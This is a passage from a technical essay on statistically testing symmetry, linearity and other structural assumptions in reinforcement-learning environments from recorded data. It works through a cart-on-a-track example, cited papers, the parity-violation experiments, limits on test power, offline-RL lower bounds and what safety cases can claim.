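An analyst might move the mirror to wherever the data fit best. For a straight line, this removes any constant offset, so the test can no longer detect one. Cholaquidis, Cuesta-Albertos and colleagues study this problem for clouds of points with an unknown mirror in *Testing invariance under parameterized group actions* (2026). Estimating the mirror changes how large a mismatch chance alone would produce. They therefore build an artificial symmetric dataset from the observations and their reflections, draw new samples from it, and estimate the mirror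 again in each one. The mismatches in these samples show how large a mismatch to expect if the symmetry is real.

The cart's analyst can take the same precaution but cannot use the same test, because that test uses only the locations of the points. Applied to the cart's positions, it would place the mirror at 2, halfway between the policy's turning points, whatever the shape of the track.

### Scoring transformed transitions

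Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2021), in *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes*, give an early method for testing a symmetry that an expert has proposed. It checks transitions but not rewards, and it assumes that the environment is deterministic. For continuous states, it works as follows:

1. Fit a density model to the recorded transitions (s, a, s′). The model is a neural network that gives high values to transitions resembling the records.
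2. Calculate the density of each recorded transition, and set a cut-off that 10% of them fall below.
3. Apply the proposed symmetry to every recorded transition.
4. Calculate the share of transformed transitions whose density is above the cut-off. This is the score.
5. Accept the symmetry if the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the expert, and add the transformed transitions to the data for learning a model.

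If the environment and the data were both perfectly symmetric, the score would be about 0.9, because 90% of the original records are above the cut-off.

Angelotti and colleagues tried this on CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and on Acrobot, in which an agent swings up a two-part pendulum by applying a torque at the joint. They used 1,000 transitions from a random policy and repeated each test five times:

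| Task | Transformation | True symmetry? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Mirror the state and the push | Yes | 0.80 ± 0.05 |
| CartPole | Shift the cart along the track | Yes | 0.25 ± 0.23 |
| CartPole | Reverse only the push | No | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Acrobot | Mirror the angles, speeds and torque | Yes | 0.86 ± 0.03 |
| Acrobot | Reverse only the torque | No | 0.35 ± 0.09 |

A threshold of 0.30 would usually reject the true shift and accept the false torque reversal. No threshold would classify both correctly by their average scores, because the false transformation's average is higher. Wrongly accepting a symmetry can also hurt the learned model's accuracy more than correctly accepting one helps it. In CartPole, adding mirrored transitions lowered the model's mean squared error by 0.0004, while adding transitions with only the push reversed raised it by 0.008, twenty times as much.

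### Why the score confuses asymmetry with missing data

The density of a transition is the product of two factors:

p(s, a, s′) = p(s, a) × P(s′ | s, a).

The density of a transition depends on two factors, how often the policy visits the state and action and how the environment responds. A symmetry of the environment concerns only the second factor, but a transformed transition can have a low density because of either one.

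Even if the cart's drift is exactly odd, the score can't be much above 0.45, because the transformation moves the 400 readings between 2 and 6 to between -6 and -2, where the data have no density. If the cart had stayed between 2 and 6, the score would be 0 even though the symmetry is perfect. A real offset of 0.014 would hardly affect the score, since it would lower the share of transformed readings above the cut-off within the overlap only from 0.90 to 0.89.

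Missing data probably explain the low score for the CartPole shift too. Under a random policy the pole soon falls, so the cart has little time to move away from its starting point, and shifting the transitions moves many of them to positions that the data barely cover.

The torque reversal, by contrast, scores high mainly because it leaves some transitions unchanged. Acrobot's three actions are a negative torque, a positive torque and no torque. Reversing a torque of zero changes nothing, so about a third of the transformed transitions are identical to recorded ones. Since 90% of those are above the cut-off, they contribute about 0.30 to the score of 0.35. An analyst should leave out any transition that the transformation doesn't change. Angelotti and colleagues warn more generally that a transformation can produce a false positive if it moves transitions only slightly or alters only a few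 of their components.

The discrete version of the method scores a proposed symmetry by the share of transformed transitions that match an estimated table of outcomes. A state-action pair with no records counts as a mismatch, so missing data lowers the score. In a grid of 100 × 100 cells whose edges wrap around, three true symmetries scored between 0.4 and 0.6 and three false ones scored 0. Counting only the pairs with records would have raised the true scores to 1, because in a deterministic environment a true symmetry never contradicts a recorded outcome.

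### Randomization tests

With sensor noise and continuous positions, exact matches no longer occur, so the analyst needs to know how much mismatch to expect by chance. *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* (Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy, 2024) provides a test that accounts for this chance mismatch and is restricted to how outcomes depend on inputs.

The test groups together inputs that the symmetry can turn into one another. Such a group is called an orbit. For the cart, each orbit is a pair of positions, x and -x, and their distance from the middle of the track identifies it. If the symmetry holds, flipping the readings from the left over to the right should make the two sides indistinguishable at any given distance. The analyst can check this in five steps:

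1. Flip every reading from the left, so that a drift of -0.12 at -1 becomes 0.12 at 1. Record which side each reading came from.
2. Calculate a statistic that compares the sides, such as the difference between their average flipped drifts.
3. Give every reading a new side at random. The chance of "left" is the share of readings at about that distance that really came from the left.
4. Recalculate the statistic, and repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say B times.
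5. Calculate the P value, (1 + the number of random statistics at least as large as the real one)/(B + 1).

If the symmetry holds, the real sides are one more random draw, so the real statistic is no more likely than the others to be among the largest 5%. The test therefore rejects a true symmetry at most 5% of the time, at any sample size, provided the chances in step 3 are exactly right. In the overlap, an offset of c changes the difference between the two averages by 2c. That difference has a standard error of 0.01, so the smallest detectable offset is still 0.014.

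Chiu and colleagues use a more general statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole distributions through a kernel. With a suitable kernel, it can also detect differences such as drift that is more variable on one side than on the other.

Missing data no longer count against the symmetry. All the readings at a distance of 4 came from the right, so step 3 always puts them back on the right, and they contribute the same amount to the real and random statistics. If the cart had stayed between 2 and 6, every random dataset would be identical to the real one, so the P value would be 1 and the density score would be 0. Neither number is evidence about the symmetry, so the analyst should always report how many readings could have changed sides. In the cart's actual data, 400 of the 800 readings could have.

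The data must include different positions on the same orbit or on nearby ones, but they don't need to cover a whole orbit. For instance, to test whether a robot's environment is the same in all directions, the analyst could compare records taken at the same distance from the centre, at angles of 10° and 40°. This tests a 30° rotation between those two places but provides no evidence about the other side of the circle.

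Mirroring whole records at random, positions included, would be simpler, but it works only if the policy visits both sides equally. The cart has 200 readings on the left and 600 on the right. Random mirroring would even out these counts, so a test comparing the mirrored data with the real data would reject symmetry because of where the cart turns round.

### Limits of the randomization test

On a continuous track, the analyst has to estimate the chances in step 3. Chiu and colleagues give each reading the side of another, chosen at random with a preference for those at a similar distance. This controls the rate of false rejections only as the amount of data grows without limit. Near the edge of the overlap, the method might assign "left" to a reading at 2.1 by copying from one at -1.9, although the cart never goes to -2.1. The analyst can avoid this by first discarding readings outside the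 overlap.

The researchers tried the test on simulated particle collisions, where the momentum of one particle should rotate along with the momentum of another. They ran the randomization tests 1,000 times at the 5% level, each time on 100 collisions, and the tests rejected this symmetry at most 0.5% of the time. When the researchers broke the symmetry by shuffling particles between collisions, the tests rejected it about 90% of the time. The 0.5% rate is far below 5%, which suggests that the approximate test is too conservative and loses some power. Because the collisions were simulated, the results are evidence about whether the simulator has this symmetry, not whether real collisions do.

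The proof assumes independent records, and correlated sensor errors would again cause too many false rejections. For the cart, the analyst could calculate one left-right difference per trip, matching the distances on each side, and randomly reverse the signs of those differences. This allows any correlation within a trip, but it requires that errors on different trips be independent and that positive and negative differences of the same size be equally likely.

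### Combining small symmetries into large ones

A single reflection gives each position one mirror image, but some symmetries can be combined to give it many equivalent positions. Repeating a rotation of 10° gives rotations of 20°, 30° and so on around the circle. Transformations that can be combined to produce all the others are called generators. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) examines when checking the generators is enough to guarantee a learned model's accuracy for every combination.

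The model has two parts: an encoder that turns a state into an internal list of numbers, and a predictor that advances those numbers by one step. Wang's Theorem A has four premises:

- Transforming a state transforms its encoding in a corresponding way.
- Transforming an encoding and an action transforms the prediction in the same way.
- The environment itself has the symmetry.
- The transformations don't change distances between encodings.

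For any combination w of the generators, any starting state x and any number of steps T, the theorem then states that

error after T steps from wx = error after T steps from x,

provided that the actions are transformed too. By the first two premises, the prediction from wx is the transformed prediction from x. By the third, the true outcome is also the transformed one. The gap between them is therefore the original gap after a transformation, and by the fourth premise its length is the same.

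Testing the generators is enough because if the premises hold for two transformations at every state, they also hold when one follows the other. In one experiment, six sign changes generated 2⁶ = 64 combinations. A model with the symmetry built in learned from the six single changes and the case of no change, and predicted all 64 almost perfectly. An ordinary network with the same training had an error of about 0.00002 on the cases it had seen and 0.59 when all six signs changed.

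The theorem guarantees that the error is the same everywhere, but not that it is small. In a test with three-dimensional rotations, the symmetric model's error was about 0.57 in every orientation. An ordinary network's error was only 0.19 to 0.27 in familiar orientations.

Wang describes all four premises as checkable on the generators, but the third concerns the environment and has to hold at every state, including those the agent has never visited. The other three concern the model, which a computer can evaluate at any state.

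Suppose the agent has visited only the angles from 0° to 50° and finds that a 10° rotation works throughout that wedge. Reaching 180° from 0° takes 18 such rotations. The composition argument holds only if the rotation works at every step, and the sixth step goes from 50° to 60°, where the agent has no data.

Small violations also add up. If each 10° rotation changes the environment's response by at most ε, then 18 rotations, which reach the opposite side of the circle, can change it by up to 18ε. A test that can rule out only violations above 0.03 per rotation would therefore allow a violation of about 0.5 there. Wang shows that predicting over many steps can increase the error further, because some environments amplify errors. Where errors double at every step, making the violation ten times smaller extends the reliable forecast by only about three steps.

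### A gradually broken symmetry

Wang tested the third premise by breaking it on purpose. The environment was a particle moving in a bowl with potential energy

V = ½(x² + (1 + 2β)y²).

When β is 0, the bowl is round and every rotation is a symmetry. Increasing β makes the bowl steeper in the y direction. Wang trained a symmetric model and an ordinary one on a 50° wedge of the circle and tested both around the whole circle.

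In the round bowl, the symmetric model's error outside the wedge was 68 to 320 times smaller than the ordinary model's. The symmetric model's error rose smoothly as the bowl became less round, but it remained the better model until a measure of the asymmetry reached a threshold between 0.01 and 0.06, depending on the run. Because this threshold varied sixfold, it is hard to set a margin in advance, even for an analyst who knows exactly how asymmetric the environment is.

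Could an agent that never left the wedge have measured the break? The formula for V shows that it could, given enough accurate data. At distance r and angle θ, the particle experiences

inward force = r(1 + β - β cos 2θ)

sideways force = -rβ sin 2θ.

In a round bowl, neither force depends on the angle. In the distorted bowl, both vary over a range of 2rβ around the full circle. Within any 50° wedge, at least one covers more than half that range. A randomization test comparing different angles within the wedge could therefore detect the distortion, although it would need more data than a test on the whole circle.

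That works because one number, β, controls the distortion everywhere. If the bowl were round except for a dent at 180°, the forces inside the wedge would be the same as in a round bowl, so data from the wedge could not reveal the dent. An agent in the wedge can estimate β only by assuming the formula for V, which is another structural assumption.

Many real symmetry breaks resemble the dent. In another of Wang's experiments, a model learned to predict how a block moves when pushed across a table in a physics simulator. The model's error was the same in every orientation, but Wang had kept the block away from the walls, where rotating the scene would change how the block moves.

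### How a local break spreads through values

A local break can affect value estimates far from the place where it occurs. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* analyses this by comparing the true environment with a symmetric version of it, made by averaging the rewards and transition probabilities over all the transformations. At each state and action, let ε_R be the difference in mean reward and ε_P the difference in transition probabilities, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. One Bellman backup in the symmetric version then differs from the true one by at most

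δ = ε_R + 2γV_max ε_P,

where V_max is the largest possible size of a value. Later backups pass the error on to earlier states, discounted by γ each time. The optimal values in the two environments can therefore differ by up to the largest δ divided by 1 - γ.

For example, suppose one place on a track gives 0.1 less reward than its mirror image. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays there forever loses 0.1/(1 - 0.9) = 1 in total discounted reward. An agent ten steps away that will pass through once loses 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.035. The difference lowers the value of every state from which the agent might reach that place.

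The general bound is often too loose to be a useful estimate. The paper's main discrete task is a 15 × 15 grid with obstacles, where the agent earns 1 at the goal and loses 0.01 per step. Suppose an obstacle blocks a move that is possible in the other three rotations of the grid. The symmetric version gives the move a 75% chance of success when the true chance is zero, so ε_P is 0.75. With γ = 0.99, the bound on the value error is about 150, although no value in the task exceeds 1 in magnitude.

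The actual errors in such a grid are largest near the obstacles and fade with distance, and an agent whose network enforced the symmetry made poor moves in the affected area. Single-step quantities are therefore better to test than returns. A test on returns might reject the symmetry at a state where the environment is symmetric, because the symmetry breaks many steps away.

A test on on-policy returns can also reject a symmetry that holds exactly, because a policy's values are symmetric only if the policy is too. In the earlier example, the reward is the drift, γ is 0.9 and the cart moves 0.1 per step. On a perfectly symmetric track, the value at 1 when moving right is about 1.89. The value at -1 when moving left would be about -1.89 under a symmetric policy, but it is about -1.27 because the cart soon turns round at -2.

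To find local breaks, the paper trains one predictor that must obey the symmetry and another that needn't. Where their predictions differ unusually strongly, the agent stops relying on the symmetry. If the agent identifies every break correctly, the value error disappears. In the grid, this agent matched a strictly symmetric one when there were no obstacles and outperformed it as the researchers added more. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a given position and orientation, strictly symmetric learning became unstable or collapsed, while the partly symmetric agent continued to learn.

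This helps learning, but it isn't a test with a known error rate. The standard cut-off for "unusually strong" is the average disagreement plus a multiple of its standard deviation, so it adapts to whatever disagreement is present. The best multiple was positive in one task and negative in another because it depends on whether breaks are rare or common, which is what a tester would want to find out.

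The method also depends on overlap between the data and their mirror image. The cart's data include no readings from -4, so mirroring them adds nothing at position 4. The symmetric and ordinary predictors can therefore agree perfectly at 4 even if the rail is warped at -4. The agents in the experiments explored as they learned, so they could run into the obstacles.

### How physicists found that they had not tested mirror symmetry

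Mirror symmetry, or parity, means that the mirror image of any physical process is also possible and equally likely. By the mid-1950s, experiments had confirmed this accurately for electromagnetism and for the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists generally assumed that it also held for weak interactions, which cause a kind of radioactivity called beta decay. But two particles, the theta and the tau, decayed in ways that parity didn't allow for a single particle, even though they seemed identical in mass and lifetime.

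Lee and Yang (1956), in *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*, reviewed the existing experiments and found that none had tested whether weak interactions conserve parity. The many experiments on beta decay had measured quantities such as the energies of the emitted electrons, which are the same in a mirror. They added parity-breaking terms to the theory and showed that measurements of this kind couldn't distinguish them from the ordinary terms.

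The cart would have the same problem if its sensor recorded the size of the drift but not its direction. A drift of 0.1x, which is odd, and a drift of 0.1|x|, which is even, would then give the same readings everywhere from -10 to 10. So besides overlap, a test of symmetry needs data on a quantity that would differ if the symmetry failed.

Lee and Yang proposed measuring one such quantity, the direction in which electrons leave a nucleus relative to its spin. In 1957, Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues made this measurement with radioactive cobalt. They cooled it to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, lined up the spins with a magnetic field, and counted the electrons emitted in one direction. Then they reversed the field, which reversed the spins, creating the mirror image of the first arrangement. If parity held, the counts would have been equal, but more electrons came out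 opposite to the spin than along it. The difference disappeared as the cobalt warmed up and the spins lost their alignment, which ruled out a simple fault in the counter.

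## Failures that no test on this data can detect

Wu could test mirror symmetry by building the mirror image of her experiment, but an agent restricted to its own records can't create a comparison missing from those records. This limits the power of every test in the earlier sections, and the limit depends on how likely the policy is to reach the places where the assumption fails.

### A limit on the power of any test

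Suppose the structural assumption is true in one environment and false in a second. The two environments have the same starting distribution and behave identically at every state-action pair outside some region B, but can differ in any way inside it. The same policy makes n independent runs, and each run enters B with probability e. A test of size a rejects the assumption with probability at most a in the first environment. The proof bounds the probability that the same test rejects it in the second.

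1. Take any single run that stays outside B. Its probability is the product p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(r₀, s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …, where p is the starting distribution and π is the policy. These two are the same in both environments. Every factor P concerns a pair outside B, so it is the same too. The run therefore has the same probability in both environments.
2. Adding up these probabilities over all runs that stay outside B gives the chance of avoiding B, which is 1 - e in both environments.
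3. The runs are independent, so the probability of a whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its runs. Any dataset in which no run enters B is therefore equally likely in both environments. The chance of getting such a dataset is (1 - e)ⁿ.
4. The test's result depends only on the dataset, and perhaps on random numbers that the analyst draws separately. The probability that no run enters B *and* the test rejects is therefore the same in both environments. In the first it is at most a, because the test rejects there with probability at most a in total. So it is at most a in the second as well.
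5. In the second environment, the test can also reject when some run does enter B. The probability of this is at most the chance that some run enters B, which is 1 - (1 - e)ⁿ.
6. Adding the two parts gives

power ≤ a + 1 - (1 - e)ⁿ.

With continuous states or readings, densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums, but the steps are the same.

The proof holds for any assumption, any test statistic, and a difference of any size inside B. It also covers an assumption that many environments satisfy, such as linearity with unknown weights, because a test of size a must limit false rejections in all of those environments, including the one that matches the false environment outside B.

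The limit on power can't be lowered in general. Suppose a single visit to B would show which environment the agent is in. A test could reject whenever a visit shows that the assumption fails, and when there are no visits, reject at random just often enough to bring its false-positive rate up to a. If a is no larger than (1 - e)ⁿ, the test's power equals the limit. The random rejections carry no information about the environment, so a sensible test would omit them and have less power.

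The same argument applies to a procedure that classifies environments as safe or unsafe. If it classifies the first environment as safe with probability p, it classifies the second as safe with probability at least p - [1 - (1 - e)ⁿ]. The two probabilities are equal when e is zero.

### The cart on a steeper track

Suppose the drift is 0.1x everywhere on one track. On another, it is 0.1x up to position 6 and then climbs by 0.3 per unit, reaching 1.5 at position 9, well above the danger limit of 1.0. Region B is the track beyond 6. The cart always turns back at 6, so e is 0. No test of size 5% can then have power above 5% against the steeper track, so no test can do better than ignoring the readings and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

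Now suppose the wheels slip and carry the cart past 6 on one trip in 10,000, and the 800 readings come from 800 independent trips. The chance that no trip goes past 6 is 0.9999⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.923. The limit on power is then 0.05 + 0.077, or about 0.13. The table gives the limit for other values of e and the smallest number of runs at which that limit reaches 80%.

| Chance of entering B per run | Limit on power with 800 runs | Fewest runs that allow 80% power |
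|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 138 |
| 0.001 | 0.60 | 1,386 |
| 0.0001 | 0.13 | 13,863 |
| 0.000001 | 0.051 | about 1.4 million |
| 0 | 0.05 | no number is enough |

The real requirements are usually much higher, because the limit covers even the case where one visit to B settles the question. If the cart slips only as far as 6.1, the drift there is 0.63 on the steeper track and 0.61 on the straight one, a difference of a fifth of the typical sensor error. Even an analyst who knew the straight line exactly would need about 200 readings at 6.1 for 80% power, which would take about 2 million trips to collect.

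### When the policy grows more cautious

An agent that learns to avoid trouble may enter B less and less often. The proof still works if the policy changes from run to run, because until some run enters B, the records have the same distribution in both environments, and so do any policies the agent derives from them. The term 1 - (1 - e)ⁿ is then replaced by the chance that at least one run enters B.

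Suppose that the chance of entering B at run t, if no earlier run has done so, is 1/(t + 10)². The chance of ever entering is at most the sum of these chances:

1/11² + 1/12² + 1/13² + … < 1/(10 × 11) + 1/(11 × 12) + 1/(12 × 13) + …

Each term on the right is a difference, such as 1/10 - 1/11, so neighbouring terms cancel and the sum is exactly 1/10. The chance of ever entering B is therefore below 0.1, and a test of size 5% has power below 0.15 however long the agent runs. (The exact chance of ever entering is 1/11, which gives a limit of about 0.141.)

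If the agent ever enters B, it will probably do so early. Once it has completed 800 runs without entering B, the chance that it ever will is 1 in 811, so continuing would hardly help, however many more runs it completes.

A policy can become steadily more cautious without this happening. If the chance of entering B at run t is 1/(t + 10) instead, the probability that the agent stays out of B for n runs is 10/(n + 10), which is about 1.2% after 800 runs and approaches zero. The result differs because these chances add up to infinity, while those in the first example have a finite sum. Since the quickest way to make an agent safe in B is to keep it out of B entirely, operators who want both safety and evidence face a conflict.

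### Three ways to hide a failure

A violation is undetectable under a policy if some environment that satisfies the assumption would produce records with the same distribution. This can happen in three main ways.

The simplest is that the agent never reaches the states where the assumption fails, as on the steeper track.

The agent may also reach the states but never take the relevant actions. The cart never pushes right at 6, so its records would be the same even if pushing right there made it skid. Steier notes that no method can reliably improve on the old policy without further assumptions when the new policy needs state-action pairs missing from the data.

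The third case is harder to spot, because the policy itself can make a nonlinear environment look linear. Let x be a machine's distance from its target and u the correction that its controller applies. The true dynamics are

next x = x + x² + u + noise,

and the policy is u = -0.5x - x². The squares cancel, so the records follow

next x = 0.5x + noise.

A second environment, in which the next x is 0.5x plus noise regardless of the correction, is linear and produces the same records. The two environments behave differently once the policy changes. With no correction at x = 2, the expected next position is 6 in the true environment and 1 in the linear one. The example is plausible because engineers often design controllers to cancel a known nonlinearity.

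This is another case of missing actions, since each position appears with only one correction. But separate counts of positions and corrections would show a wide range of both, so the analyst has to look at the combinations.

A little randomness in the policy would make this failure detectable. Suppose the controller adds random jitter with standard deviation 0.01 to u, the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and 800 one-step runs start at positions spread evenly from -2 to 2. The analyst regresses the next position on x, u and x². The coefficient on x² is 1, its standard error is about 0.35, and the test rejects linearity about 80% of the time. However, the jitter provides evidence only about corrections close to the usual ones, so the data may give no sign that a large correction would break the machine.

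### Never, or just not yet?

Some failures are detectable in principle, but only with an impractical amount of data. This can happen because the policy hardly ever enters B. Suppose a policy picks one of two actions at random at each step, and only one sequence of 30 actions leads into B. Then e is 2⁻³⁰, and the analyst needs at least 1.5 billion runs for 80% power. It can also happen because the violation is small. The narrow bump in the drift from the section on smoothness lies inside the visited region, but detecting it would take about 30,000 readings.

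More data can help with these failures, but no amount of data from the same policy helps when e is zero. The analyst may not be able to tell from the records which case applies. If none of the 800 trips went past 6, the 95% upper confidence limit for e is about 0.0037, so the records are consistent both with a cart that can never go past 6 and with one that does so about once in 270 trips.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when some group of patients never receives a treatment. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) distinguishes two explanations. If nobody in the group could have received the treatment, its effect on them is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine it. If they could have received it but nobody in the sample did, this is an estimation problem that a larger sample may solve. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity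 Issues* (2025) gives medical contraindications and legal bans as reasons why a group could not receive a treatment.

In an example from Zivich and colleagues, all 15 people in one group took the action under study. In the wider population, everyone in that group might take it, or 1% might not. If 1% don't, about 86% of samples of 15 would still contain only people who did, so choosing between the two explanations requires background knowledge.

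The operators of an artificial agent can often read its policy. If the code gives a right push at 6 a probability of zero, they know that more runs will never produce one. It is harder to establish whether the agent can reach a state, because that also depends on the environment. For example, a loose rail joint might throw the cart past 6 in a later run.

### What the offline lower bounds show

Research on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset, has produced many impossibility results. These results concern a different task from testing and are easy to overinterpret.

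The best-known example comes from Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* They assume that every policy's value function is linear in d known features, and that the records cover all d directions of feature space as evenly as possible. They prove that estimating a policy's value to within a constant error can still require on the order of (d/2)ᴴ records, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

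Each step in the construction has d/2 ordinary states and one special state, and only the ordinary states appear in the records as starting points. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the ordinary ones divided by √(d/2). If every ordinary state has value v, then by linearity the special state has value √(d/2) × v. One of the two actions leads from every ordinary state to the next step's special state, so the ordinary states one step earlier have this larger value under that action. The value grows by a factor of √(d/2) with each step back towards the start.

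With d = 8 and H = 20, the factor is 2 per step and about a million in total. The policy's value is then 0 or 1 depending on a difference of one millionth in the average reward at the last step. The rewards at that step are random, either 1 or -1, so detecting such a small difference takes about a trillion records.

This is a lower bound on learning, because it compares two environments that *both* satisfy the assumption. Every policy's value function is linear whether the average final reward is zero or a millionth, so a test of linearity should accept in both cases and doesn't need to tell them apart. A lower bound on testing requires one environment that satisfies the assumption and one that violates it, with records that are hard to distinguish. The power of a test is at most a + d, where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions of records, which is the largest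 difference in the probability they give to any event. The two-environment proof shows that d is at most 1 - (1 - e)ⁿ.

A small change to the construction gives such a pair. Set all rewards to zero, except that in one of the two environments the special state at the last step gives reward 1. Linearity fails in that environment because the ordinary states have value 0, which would require the special state to have value 0 too. But the records contain no rewards from the special state, so they look the same as records from the environment with no rewards. Even with infinitely many records, a 5% test would have only 5% power. Testing is therefore impossible here, whereas learning under a true assumption is possible but needs a very large amount of data. We could have anticipated this from the counting rule given earlier, because each step has d recorded state-action pairs and d independent features,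 so m - d is zero and a linear function can fit any values at those pairs.

Testing can also be easier than learning. Suppose the records included another state at the last step, with the same features as an ordinary state but a reward that is always 1. Linearity would require the two states to have the same average reward, and a handful of records from each would refute it. We therefore can't infer how many records this test needs from the trillion needed for learning.

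On-policy data also avoid part of the problem. In Wang and colleagues' second construction, one policy gathers all the data, but they point out that no such hardness result can apply to estimating that policy's own value, because the analyst can average its returns. If the total reward in an episode is between -1 and 1, 738 episodes are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, however long the episodes are. The exponential data requirement arises when the analyst uses one policy's records to predict how a different policy would do.

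### Later lower bounds

With discounting, even unlimited data can fail to determine a state's value. *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) gives an example with two states. State A leads to state B with no reward, and B then gives reward r at every step forever. The data contain only the step from A to B. If A has the single feature γ and B has the feature 1, the values are linear for every r. With γ = 0.9 and r anywhere between 0 and 1, the value of A could be anything from 0 to 9. The feature covariance is 0.81, which looks like good coverage.

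A better plan for gathering data doesn't always help. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Zanette (2020) lets the analyst choose the best possible set of state-action pairs in advance and observe the exact reward and transition probabilities at each. For some problems, the number of pairs needed still grows roughly as (1/(1 - γ))ᵈ, because the crucial information lies in a tiny region of feature space that the analyst can't locate before seeing some results. For some of these problems, an agent that chooses each step using earlier results finds the region easily, so the difficulty comes from fixing the plan in advance.

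Other results concern data that cover every state a policy might reach. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the number of records needed can still grow as the cube root of the number of states, even with only two candidate value functions. Their data include states that no policy can reach, which are hard to tell apart from reachable ones in a large environment. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this unnatural feature in proving the exponential bound mentioned earlier on evaluating one policy from another's data. Their bound holds even when the records are complete runs.

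The difficulty in this construction comes from states that have the same value but lead to different states. The candidate value functions do not distinguish them, and in a large environment the agent rarely sees the same state twice. The analyst can therefore do no better than treat such states as one, which may badly misrepresent where the new policy would go.

The most recent of these bounds, from Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, concerns the choice of a policy. It assumes Bellman completeness as well as realizability, and data that cover the best policy but not all others. The function class contains just four functions. Of two opening actions, one gives a slightly higher average reward. The best final action gives the same reward after either opening, but the data include that action only in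 the states that the better opening leads to. The learner therefore has to find out which opening leads to those states, and the class doesn't help because it gives the same value to the intermediate states on both sides. If the two openings differ in average reward by Δ and the number of states is very large, learning a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of 1/(εΔ²) records. Even a short list of possible value functions may therefore not be enough to choose a safe policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei add that when the data are fixed, the learner can't use its own policy to help test whether a candidate model is plausible.

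These results don't rule out offline learning in general. They are consistent with the polynomial bound from Tkachuk and colleagues, which requires linear values for every policy, complete runs of a known policy and good coverage. The first construction from Wang and colleagues, for example, lacks good coverage because its special states never appear as starting points in the records.

### Is simplicity evidence?

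Many people will feel that the steeper track isn't worth taking seriously, because one straight line is simpler than a line that changes slope at 6, exactly where the cart turns back.

It can count in the prior, the probabilities that the operators assign before seeing the readings. Bayes' rule gives the odds afterwards:

odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data | straight track) / P(data | steeper track).

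If the cart never goes past 6, the first three steps of the proof show that the two probabilities of the data are equal, so their ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Operators who start at 99 to 1 in favour of the straight track will still be at 99 to 1 after 800 readings or 800 million. They may be right to accept a 1% risk, but the 1% comes entirely from their prior.

A prior can contain real knowledge. If one factory made all the rails to the same design, a sudden change at 6 is less likely than if two firms had each built half the track. That information comes from outside the records. Zivich and colleagues similarly argue that statistical models can fill in missing combinations of patients and treatments only by restricting the possible answers, so the analyst has to assume that the restriction is correct. Flexible machine learning also requires this assumption. In their example, a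 random forest gave sensible estimates for the group with missing data when each final category had to contain at least 10 people, but lowering the minimum to 5 could make the calculation divide by zero.

Passing a test can make a hidden failure more likely. Suppose the operators initially give a 50% chance to a track that is straight everywhere, 40% to one that curves visibly between -2 and 6, and 10% to one that steepens only beyond 6. The readings rule out the visible curve. This raises the chance of a straight track from 50% to 83% and the chance of a hidden bend from 10% to 17%. A straight track is still five times as likely as a hidden bend, as it was before the test.

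The best argument for simplicity is that a long stretch of straight track is evidence that the track's slope rarely changes. Suppose that changes of slope occur at random places, at an unknown average rate that is the same along the whole track, and that the operators' prior for this rate is an exponential distribution with a mean of one change every 3 units. They would initially give a 50% chance of no change between 6 and 9. After finding no change in the 8 units from -2 to 6, they would raise this to 79%.

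This reasoning is sound and consistent with the earlier result. The readings don't change the odds between any two tracks that agree from -2 to 6. The 50% rose because the readings eliminated tracks with changes in the visited region, and the prior treated those tracks as likely to have more changes beyond it. The prior links the two regions by assuming a single rate for the whole track, and the readings can't test whether the rate is the same beyond 6.

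Simplicity is also hard to define. Let z equal x up to position 6 and 6 + 3(x - 6) beyond it. The drift on the steeper track is exactly 0.1z, a straight line through zero, while the drift on the straight track bends when plotted against z. A feature like z is usually contrived, but the more natural-looking x could easily be the wrong feature if the cart measured its position by counting wheel turns and the wheels began to slip at position 6. No test on the records can distinguish x from z, because the two are equal at every position the cart has visited.

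There may also be a reason for the track to change near the point where the cart turns back. If the designers chose 6 as the turning point because nobody had inspected the rail beyond it, or because an earlier cart had trouble further on, then the track beyond 6 is more likely than most to be different. The bend doesn't have to be exactly at 6, since a steep enough one at 7 or 8 would also put the cart in danger at 9.

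## What a safety argument can claim after a rejection or a pass

The cart's operators can't use readings from -2 to 6 to rule out a steeper track beyond 6, but they still have to decide what they can claim from those readings. In many industries, engineers set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A test of linearity, smoothness or symmetry can supply some of the evidence for a safety case.

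### After a rejection

If the test for curvature rejects, at least one assumption in the joint hypothesis is false in the visited region, unless the rejection is a false alarm (the test has a 5% false-alarm rate). The drift may be curved, the sensor errors may be correlated, or the track may have changed between readings. A guarantee that needs every assumption in the joint hypothesis to hold exactly no longer applies.

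The rejection removes a reason to believe that the cart would be safe at 9, but it doesn't give the operators a reason to believe that 9 is dangerous. The cart's current policy turns back at 6, where the drift is only about 0.6. The prediction at 9 may even be too high. If the coefficient on x² is -0.002 and the curve continues, the drift there is about 0.81 instead of 0.9. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), zero confidence in a claim means that the argument doesn't adequately support it, though the claim may still be true.

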